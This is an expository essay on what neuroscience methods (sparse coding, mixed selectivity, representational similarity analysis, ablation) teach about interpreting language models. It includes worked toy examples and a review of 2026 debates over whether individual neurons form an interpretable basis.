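# Sparse coding, representational geometry and manifold methods: lessons from neuroscience for interpreting language models

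## What brain recordings and model activations have in common

Systems neuroscientists study how groups of nerve cells produce perception, memory and movement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, try to explain what artificial neural networks, especially large language models, do from the computations inside them. Both groups fit sparse dictionaries to activity, compare the geometry of responses, look for low-dimensional structure and train decoders, but neuroscientists have had decades longer to learn how each method misleads. How much of their experience applies to language models depends on what brain recordings and model activations have in common and how they differ.

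### A table of inputs and units

A neuroscientist shows an animal a series of pictures and counts how often each recorded cell fires in response to each one. An interpretability researcher feeds a language model a series of texts and records the number each hidden unit outputs for each one. This number is the unit's activation, and it corresponds to a cell's firing rate. Both researchers end up with a table that has one row per input and one column per unit. Here, "neuron" and "unit" both refer to either a brain cell or a hidden unit in a network's feed-forward layers.

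| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red brick | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Green apple | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green brick | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a list of three numbers, so it is a point in a space with one axis per unit, called activation space. A real model's activation space has thousands of axes and can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

Unit 1 responds to colour, unit 2 to the kind of object, and unit 3 to both, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when the things it responds to seem unrelated. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the neuron's activation affect behaviour connected with each of the concepts. A feature is a property of the input, such as redness, that researchers suppose the network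 represents. Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the structure in activation space that represents the property, and many papers switch between the two senses.

A dictionary is a set of directions in activation space, called atoms, from which an analyst tries to rebuild every row. The toy table needs only two atoms, (2, 0, 1) for red and (0, 2, 1) for apple. The red apple is their sum, and the green brick uses neither. Sparse coding searches for a large dictionary in which each row needs only a few atoms, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this for another network's activations. Dictionaries for language models usually have many more atoms than the model has units because, under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The red and apple atoms overlap a little, since both involve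 unit 3.

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances between rows. The red apple's row is about 2.2 from the rows for the red brick and the green apple, and about 3.5 from the row for the green brick. These distances don't refer to particular units, so an analyst can compare two systems that have no units in common. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does this by correlating the systems' tables of distances.

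All four points also lie on a plane, because unit 3 is always half the sum of the other two. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, would therefore need only two directions. With a hundred apples ripening from green to red, the points might trace a curve. A manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface like this, near which high-dimensional activity lies.

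A probe, or decoder, is a simple model trained to predict a variable from the rows. It can read colour from unit 1 alone, or from twice unit 3 minus unit 2, which is 2 for red things and 0 for green ones. A probe could therefore recover colour even if the table lacked unit 1. An intervention changes the activity itself. Subtracting the red atom from the red apple's row gives exactly the green apple's row, and an experimenter can make that change while the network is running to test whether its later activity or output shifts accordingly.

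### How a language model fills the table

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something back:

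h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The second step, the feed-forward or MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

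Each row of the matrix W₁ holds the weights of one neuron. The neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream, adding a constant and applying a nonlinear function σ, which in the original transformer replaced negative values with zero. It then multiplies the matching column of W₂ by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and many recent models use a more elaborate MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

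Each row of the table usually stands for one token in its context, so a document of a thousand tokens yields a thousand rows. The columns depend on where the analyst records. Recording the MLP neurons gives one table, and recording the residual stream gives another with fewer columns. The residual stream's columns are not neurons in the sense above, since they only hold running sums. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that neurons and attention heads are coordinates of the architecture, while features are hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

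### Which methods correspond

| Neuroscience | Language models | What the analyst hopes to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve: a cell's firing rate as one property of the stimulus varies | Top-activating examples: the texts that drive a unit hardest | What a unit responds to |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis: a classifier applied to patterns in a brain scan | Linear probe | What information the activity contains |
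| RSA on recordings | RSA on layers or whole models | Which inputs the system treats as similar |
| PCA and manifold methods on cell populations | The same methods on activations | How many dimensions the activity fills, and in what shape |
| Sparse coding models of the visual cortex | Sparse autoencoders | Candidate features |
| Lesions, cooling, and optogenetics (switching cells on or off with light) | Ablation (removing a unit's contribution), patching in activity from another input, steering along a direction | Whether the activity matters for behaviour |

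Some of these rows describe closer relations than others. Keller and Eisenmann call linear probing essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, and the procedure is the same. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs directly to work on sparse coding and dictionary learning from the 1990s onwards. Tuning curves and top-activating examples match more loosely, because a tuning curve also shows the weak and middling responses. Ablation is a more general parallel, since researchers in most experimental sciences remove a part to see what happens.

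In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) regards interpretability as in spirit a branch of neuroscience, and treats Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 recordings from single visual cells as the model for top-activating examples. Neuroscientists have also borrowed methods from interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for brain recordings that separated two overlapping signals in dopamine neurons, one for the value of a stimulus and one for its salience. Ba asks whether the extracted components are the true ones, a question also faced by people who use sparse autoencoders on language models.

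### The case for borrowing lessons

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, begin with the criticism that interpretability methods produce a false sense of understanding. Cognitive neuroscientists had faced the same criticism and developed partial remedies. The paper's running example is factual recall. Researchers had found that certain MLP layers carry factual information, but later work showed that intervening where a fact is stored does not necessarily edit it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the explanation fell short because it identified a location but not the steps involved in recall. They point to speech research, where neuroscientists had long known which circuits mattered but understood them better only after someone proposed what computations speech processing requires.

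Their remedy adapts a scheme from the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, and describes a system at four levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm, the elementary operations and the parts that carry them out. For factual recall, the problem is to return "Paris" when given "France" and "capital". The algorithm could boost everything associated with the subject and everything associated with the relation, combine the two and pick the strongest candidate. The elementary operation could be a key–value memory, in which a key detects a pattern and a value supplies the information associated with it. An MLP layer could implement this, with the rows of W₁ as keys and the columns of W₂ as values. This account is specific enough to test. If it is right, some rows of W₁ should respond strongly to the subject's tokens, and the matching columns of W₂ should promote the subject's attributes.

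Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that would be likely to reveal the absence of the supposed mechanism if it were absent. At a minimum, the predictions should differ from those for an untrained network. An untrained network is one kind of null model, which is data or a network that lacks the structure of interest and goes through the same analysis.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares brain recordings and model activations one inference at a time. Its basic premise is that every conclusion depends partly on how researchers measured. The paper sets out five principles and, for each of the first three, pairs a finding about brains with one about artificial networks.

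The choice to study neurons, features or circuits should itself count as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode task variables from a population after excluding the individually selective cells, and in artificial networks a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor predictor of its importance. Researchers should also distinguish the information a system contains from the information it uses. Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise objects. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

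Third, evidence that a part matters does not establish what it does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch immediately impairs singing because it also disturbs downstream circuits, but the bird recovers after a permanent lesion to that region. In language models, later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varies with the input.

The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another. When experimenters briefly silenced the motor planning area in one hemisphere of mice preparing a movement, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the movement, which suggests that each side can restore the other. The last principle is to look for what stays constant when the training run, the task or the size of the model changes. An analyst can change the training run by varying its seed, the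 random starting point. A circuit's algorithm can persist while different components carry it out.

Both are position papers, with examples chosen to fit their arguments. The pairs show that an error known from brain research can also occur in a network, which is reason enough to check for it, but not how often it does. Interpretability researchers met at least one problem late. Sharkey notes that neuroscientists had reported mixed selectivity since perhaps 1998, yet polysemantic neurons still caused a crisis in interpretability two decades later. Even so, Sharkey doubts that knowing the older literature would have saved much time, and thinks interpretability has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of ideas. The researcher Adam Shai, in a comment on the same post, is more pessimistic about the borrowed framework. Experiments on language models have been easy for years,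 and Shai considers the modest progress since then weak evidence that the framework is the wrong one.

Neuroscience has no agreed set of methods for interpretability researchers to adopt. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the field's Cosyne conference, reports a tutorial on comparing neural signals whose message was that some ways of comparing them are definitely wrong and no single way is best. So interpretability researchers can mostly learn from neuroscience which methods to avoid.

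### What full access changes

No brain recording captures the activity of every neuron separately. Electrodes reach only some cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, and its smallest unit of volume typically covers 27 cubic millimetres. By Keller and Eisenmann's account, each unit averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Cortical cells are also noisy, so neuroscientists have to ask whether a difference between two responses reflects the stimuli or unreliable firing.

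*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists reasons why artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit on millions of inputs, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same units later. They can read the strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists struggle even to map which cells connect. They can also alter a single unit or weight exactly. Because many units share weights, there are fewer distinct neurons to study. The early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have about a thousand, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Transformers similarly use the same MLP neurons at every token position. Researchers in different laboratories can all study the same unit, such as the car detector 4c:447 in InceptionV1, whereas a neuroscientist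 loses a cell when the electrode comes out. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) adds that researchers can measure and replicate a model's training history.

Some neuroscience techniques are therefore unnecessary for interpreting language models. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that many of the field's methods are carefully designed to work with few, noisy samples, a problem that interpretability researchers do not have. For example, averaging responses to a repeated stimulus gains nothing when the model produces the same activations each time. But the texts an analyst picks are still a small sample of all possible texts, and anyone who screens thousands of units for a match will find some by chance, as fMRI researchers learned from their false positives.

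*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, more radically, that the comparison was faulty from the start, because biological neurons are real, measurable objects and researchers wrongly extended this status to artificial ones. A single number cannot capture a nerve impulse, and simulating one biological cell can take a thousand artificial units. This is a fair warning against treating the single unit as the natural thing to interpret, but it is a weaker objection to using the same methods on brains and models. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that an analysis method needs data with the properties it assumes, and does not need the two systems to work alike. Neuroscientists already apply the same method to two species, and may find that the species differ.

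### Difficulties that remain

Lindsay proposed trying neuroscience's tools on artificial networks because researchers can observe everything inside them. When an analysis of brain data fails, the researcher can blame an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state. Neither excuse applies to an artificial network, so if the explanation is still unsatisfying, then "recording technology was never the only bottleneck". It is also easy to find a plausible story about a complex system. Lindsay cites Jonas and Kording's 2017 study of a microprocessor as one reason for concern, and recommends using each story to predict the result of a new experiment.

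Even complete records of activity do not show for certain what a unit responds to. Olah's essay describes a unit that seems to detect dog heads but may instead detect an ear, a fur texture, or something that tends to appear with dogs. The analyst does not have a full list of the alternatives. This makes it risky to conclude from observed activity that a particular mental process or concept is present, which is called reverse inference.

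There may also be no short explanation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue that a compact model of a network's computations cannot work in domains where the environment cannot be described compactly, and that researchers should concentrate on objectives, learning rules and architectures. Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than the full list of weights and activations, but grants that a satisfying one is not guaranteed.

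Another issue is identifiability, meaning whether the data and the method's assumptions single out one answer. In the toy table, the atoms for red and apple reconstruct every row exactly. If we add a third atom, (2, 2, 2), for red apples, the reconstruction is still exact and no row needs more than one atom, so the second description is better by the usual standard of sparse coding. More recordings of these four inputs would not help us choose between the two descriptions, because every number is already known and free of noise. Whether the network represents red apples separately, or only redness and apples, depends on what its later layers do with the row.

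## Choosing the unit to study: neurons, populations or learned features

Anyone who fits a dictionary has already decided that single units are the wrong things to interpret. Many neuroscientists came to distrust single units over several decades, though some still defend them. Interpretability researchers abandoned them much faster, but several returned to studying them in 2026.

### From the single cell to the population

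In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which what someone perceives at any moment corresponds to activity in a small number of high-level cells, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Jerzy Konorski had suggested in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" cells, each of which recognises one familiar thing, such as a particular face. Recordings from the visual system made these ideas plausible. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations, cells in the later area V4 to textures and colours, and cells in the inferotemporal cortex to particular faces or objects. The modelling study *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* aims to reproduce this progression.

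The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, fitted the doctrine less well. Around 2000, Earl Miller and John Duncan reported that about 30% of its neurons seemed to take part when animals sorted images into categories. According to Medical Xpress (2024), sceptics scoffed at the idea that the brain would devote so many cells to one task. Miller and Duncan replied that the same cells might also serve many other tasks.

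In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Miller, Stefano Fusi and colleagues examined this possibility in recordings from monkeys that saw two pictures in a row and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The task, the first picture and the second picture all varied. The researchers removed each cell's selectivity for one of these variables, so that its average response no longer distinguished, say, recognition from recall. A decoder could still read the variable from the population. This is possible because a cell may fire more for recall after one pair of pictures and more for recognition after another. Those preferences cancel in the average, but a decoder can still use them if it can distinguish the combinations. The dimensionality of the activity also collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. That is a correlation, but one would expect it if the animals relied on these responses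 to combinations of variables.

An experimenter who had looked only for "task cells" would have missed most of this. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Fusi says neuroscientists spent decades "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) concluded that because the firing of a neuron with mixed selectivity can signal several things, it can be interpreted only alongside the activity of other neurons. They link this to an updated neuron doctrine in which the functional unit is an ensemble of cells.

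### Why mixing helps a simple readout

Fusi and colleagues add that a population must carry information in a form that downstream cells can use. The retina, for instance, passes on everything a person needs to recognise a face, but no weighted sum of retinal responses picks out one person from every angle. Mixed selectivity can help if it is nonlinear, meaning a cell's response is more than a weighted sum of its responses to each variable.

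Suppose an animal gets a reward for red bricks and green apples, and nothing for red apples and green bricks. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, under which neither colour nor kind of object predicts the reward alone. Two neurons are enough to read it out:

| Input | Reward | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | No | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red brick | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green apple | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
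| Green brick | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A mixes the variables linearly, adding one unit of activity for red and one for apple. Its response to the rewarded inputs falls between its responses to the other two, so no threshold on A separates them. Neuron B fires only for the combination of red and apple. A downstream cell that subtracts B from A can separate the rewarded inputs from the other two.

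Adding more cells like A would not have worked. In any linearly mixed cell, the responses to the red apple and the green brick add up to the same total as the responses to the red brick and the green apple. The same is true of any weighted sum of such cells, so the sum cannot be high for both members of one pair and low for both members of the other. *Neural population coding* shows this geometrically with two linearly mixed neurons, whose responses to a set of stimuli all fall on a line. Nonlinear mixing spreads the responses out so that a simple linear decoder can separate them.

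The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows with the number of variables. Two binary variables give four inputs, which can be divided into two groups in seven ways. A weighted sum of linear cells can read out six of these, all but XOR. Three binary variables give eight inputs, which can be divided in 127 ways, and linear cells are enough for only 51 of these. If the population has enough different nonlinear mixtures, a weighted sum can read out all 127, at least when noise is low.

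### Cells with one job

Some neurons are specialised. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports prefrontal neurons that responded only to number, only to the order of the numbers or only to the decision, as well as neurons that responded to a mix of these. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, defenders of specialisation cite direction-selective cells in the visual cortex and two studies of rat prefrontal neurons tuned to confidence and reward. The neuroscientist Liam Paninski objects that researchers in such studies typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss less active neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli.

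Even with a fair sample, finding a few specialised cells would not show that the population divides into types. Each cell can be plotted as a point whose coordinates give how strongly its firing depends on colour, on shape and on their combination. If cells mix the variables at random, the points form a round cloud, and some lie close to an axis by chance. Someone who picked out those cells could report "colour cells" and "shape cells" in a population that has no such groups. If there are real types, the points form separate clumps, which may lie away from the axes because many cells can share the same mixture. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, call the first arrangement category-free mixed selectivity and the second categorical mixed selectivity.

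In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues looked for clusters of units with similar responses among more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while the animals turned a wheel to centre an image. They found clusters in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, The Transmitter reports, the response profiles formed no distinct groups, and regions with less clustering had higher-dimensional activity. Fusi, one of the researchers, calls specialised neurons the exceptions. But all the mice did the same simple task, and Fusi acknowledges that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

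Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found that the answer can change within one brain region. They recorded 376 neurons, a new sample in each session, as two macaques learned an XOR rule for colours and shapes from scratch. They used regression to estimate each neuron's selectivity for colour, for shape and for the XOR combination. If each neuron is plotted as a point using these three estimates, the covariance matrix of the estimates across neurons describes the shape of the resulting cloud. The team compared this matrix with those expected from two models. In one, selectivity was random and the cloud was round. In the other, neurons were strongly selective only for the XOR combination, which is all the task requires. The team first tested the measure on artificial populations that blended the two models in known proportions,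 and it tracked those proportions.

Early in training the monkeys' neurons resembled the random model, and by the last stage they resembled the XOR-selective one. A decoder became worse at reading colour and shape but no worse at reading the XOR. The share of variance along the first principal component rose from 47% to 58%. Wójcik and colleagues explain the shift as a trade-off. A randomly mixed code lets a simple decoder read almost any rule, which is useful before the animal knows which rule counts. But in their simulations, a decoder trained to read the XOR on blue stimuli performed at chance on green ones with the randomly mixed code and perfectly with the XOR-selective code. Two laboratories recording from the same area could therefore correctly report mixed cells in one case and specialised cells in the other if their animals were at different stages of training.

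### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers began with single neurons too, but some neurons respond to unrelated things. A famous example is an image-model neuron that fires for cars seen from the front and also for the faces of cats. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In a one-layer model that Anthropic (2023) studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and the team concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

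The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons stores five features by giving each one a direction in the plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. When one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1, readouts along the two neighbouring directions give 0.31, and the remaining two give −0.81. A threshold at 0.5 recovers the right feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours occur together, each of their readouts falls to 0.19, while the readout for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme works only if features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, because nearly every feature's direction involves both neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar five-concept scheme and an Anthropic experiment in which a small network had to store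 400 features in 30 neurons.

Single units respond to several things both in neural recordings with mixed selectivity and in language models with superposition, but the explanations are opposite. Nonlinear mixed selectivity spreads a few variables over many dimensions so that later cells can read out many combinations, whereas superposition packs many features into fewer dimensions. Neuroscientists who suspect mixed selectivity can study the whole population by training decoders or measuring its geometry, while interpretability researchers who suspect superposition train a sparse autoencoder to recover the individual features. The autoencoder's learned features then become the units of study, but they belong to a second model, and retraining it from another seed can produce different ones.

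### The return to neurons in 2026

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE features. They also traced subject–verb agreement to about 100 neurons. By November there was enough interest in neurons for Neuronpedia to announce pages for 8.6 million of them, across nine models, in *The Residual Stream* (2026).

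In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued against superposition. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata also retrained the model with architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had many neurons that respond to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many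 kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but it doesn't show how language models store features.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, and what they count needs some explanation. In the gated MLPs of many recent models, a neuron's activation is a product:

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

Here h is the residual stream, g and u are two sets of learned weights, and SiLU is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs and approaches its input for large positive ones. Because the second factor can have either sign, a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations as two "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

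These figures depend on how an auditor counts jobs, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy" in training, then came to detect "diy" and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as orderly growth, but a stricter auditor might count two jobs.

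Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) measured how much a model depends on weak activations. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easy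 to distinguish from text that activates a neuron with a narrow subject.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The fact is thus spread over a population of neurons that can still be interpreted individually, which combines two positions that neuroscientists tended to treat as rivals.

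The most direct reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared on 28 November and extended the ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which have no experts, including about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

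inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept leaves something out. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting its neurons brings the share kept to about 18%. With all active neurons ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made them look almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. No one has reported this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token it is.

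These results are compatible because each measures something different. Cammarata's 90% is about whether a reader would give one label to the inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron can fail that test and still pass Shone and Dunlap's. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer, so its inputs are unrelated but its contribution is the same. Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a rate per case, and a neuron could stay within it while doing different things in different contexts. The ablation figure measures how concentrated a layer's activity is, and it would be the same even if every remaining neuron were unintelligible.

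If a full account of one predicted token involves 286,000 neurons, as in inneratom-ai's counts, it is too long for anyone to read, however clear each label is. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons because they were explaining one behaviour. Whether neurons are a good unit therefore depends partly on how much of the model's output the analyst wants to explain.

### Checks before fixing a unit

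The best unit to study depends partly on the purpose of the analysis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons with trained tools for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. A trained classifier is probably the better choice for someone who only needs a detector and has the labels. Neurons are more attractive for finding out what a model does before anyone knows which labels to collect.

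A claim about single neurons also needs a comparison with arbitrary directions in the same activation space. Rotating the axes of that space changes what each column of the table responds to, but does not change the distances between rows or the performance of an unrestricted linear decoder. Good decoding or a tidy geometry is therefore not evidence that the neuron is the right unit. If random directions are as sparse and as easy to describe as neurons, the neuron axes have no special status. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their study of modes. An analyst who prefers SAE features should run the same tests on neurons before training a dictionary.

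For any unit, the analyst should repeat the labelling at several activation thresholds and check how the unit affects the model's output as well as which inputs activate it. An ablation study should report both the number and the share of units kept, and count every component left running. Before attributing a variable to a few selective units, it also helps to remove them and try to decode the variable from the rest. If decoding still works, the remaining units also hold the information, though later layers may not use those copies.

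The choice of texts can invalidate these conclusions, much as using one simple task or studying one stage of training can mislead a neuroscientist. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents were used to produce the 2026 findings and suggests harder ones: patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. A neuron that has one role in ordinary web text may have another in these texts, where a safety researcher would most want its label to be accurate.

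## Learning a sparse dictionary: what it explained in the visual cortex

Sparse coding became well known as an explanation of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Each simple cell responds best to edges at a particular position and scale, and the pattern of light and dark that drives it is called its receptive field. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe photographs of nature using few active elements at a time. The program learned patterns much like these receptive fields without any data from cells.

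### The objective and its two steps

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, model a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of atoms. They look for the atoms and weights that minimise

E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

Here I(x) is the brightness of pixel x, φᵢ is an atom, aᵢ is the coefficient giving the amount of that atom in the patch, and σᵢ is the coefficient's usual size. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results. Each penalizes one large coefficient less than several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. With |x|, for example, the penalty is 2 for coefficients of 1 and 1, but 1.41 for coefficients of 1.41 and 0.

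Training alternates between two steps. First the program holds the atoms fixed and adjusts the coefficients for each patch until E stops falling. Then it holds the coefficients fixed and moves each atom a little in the direction that reduces the remaining error:

Δφᵢ = η⟨(I − Î)aᵢ⟩

Î is the reconstruction, η is a small step size, and the angle brackets mean an average over patches. An atom changes most when it is strongly active on patches that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

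The first step can be done by hand for a patch of two pixels with brightness (3, 4). Suppose the dictionary has three atoms of length 1, which are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two pixels require only two atoms, so the dictionary is overcomplete and many combinations reconstruct the patch exactly. One is 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, and another is 5 times the third. With S(x) = |x|, every σ equal to 1 and λ = 0.4, the first combination has a penalty of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the second has a penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Reducing the third atom's coefficient to 4.8 adds 0.04 of squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.08, which brings their sum to its minimum of 1.96.

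| Atom | Overlap with the patch | Overlap after subtracting the other atoms' share | Coefficient | Coefficient without the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 − 0.6 × 4.8 = 0.12 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 − 0.8 × 4.8 = 0.16 | 0 | 3.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The table shows how a network of cells could find this answer. Each atom's cell starts with the atom's overlap with the patch, and the other active cells inhibit it in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with its own. The cell becomes active only if the remainder exceeds λ/2, here 0.2. Otherwise, activating it would add more penalty than it removes error. The first two atoms fall below this threshold and stay at zero, but all three would be active without the inhibition.

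In the second step only the third atom changes, because the other coefficients are zero. The remaining error, (0.12, 0.16), points in the same direction as the atom, so the update lengthens the atom. A longer atom needs a smaller coefficient, which lowers the penalty without making the code sparser. Olshausen and Field prevent this by adjusting the atoms' lengths so that every coefficient keeps the same variance. If patches tended to fall to one side of the atom, the update would also turn it towards them.

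### Edges from photographs

In a companion paper, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known components: single pixels, gratings and overlapping edge-like patterns. The method recovered the components in each case. They then trained 192 atoms, starting from random values, on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. They filtered the photographs beforehand because coarse variations in brightness would otherwise have dominated the error. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of atoms were small, oriented and selective for a particular scale.

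The average atom responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide and was 1.3 times as long as it was broad. For simple cells the figures are about 1.5 octaves and about 2 times, which Olshausen and Field considered reasonably similar. The coefficients were also very sparse, with a kurtosis of 20 (kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large). But the kurtosis was already 7 for the random atoms before training. The penalty pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the dictionary, so a sparse code is poor evidence that the atoms are meaningful.

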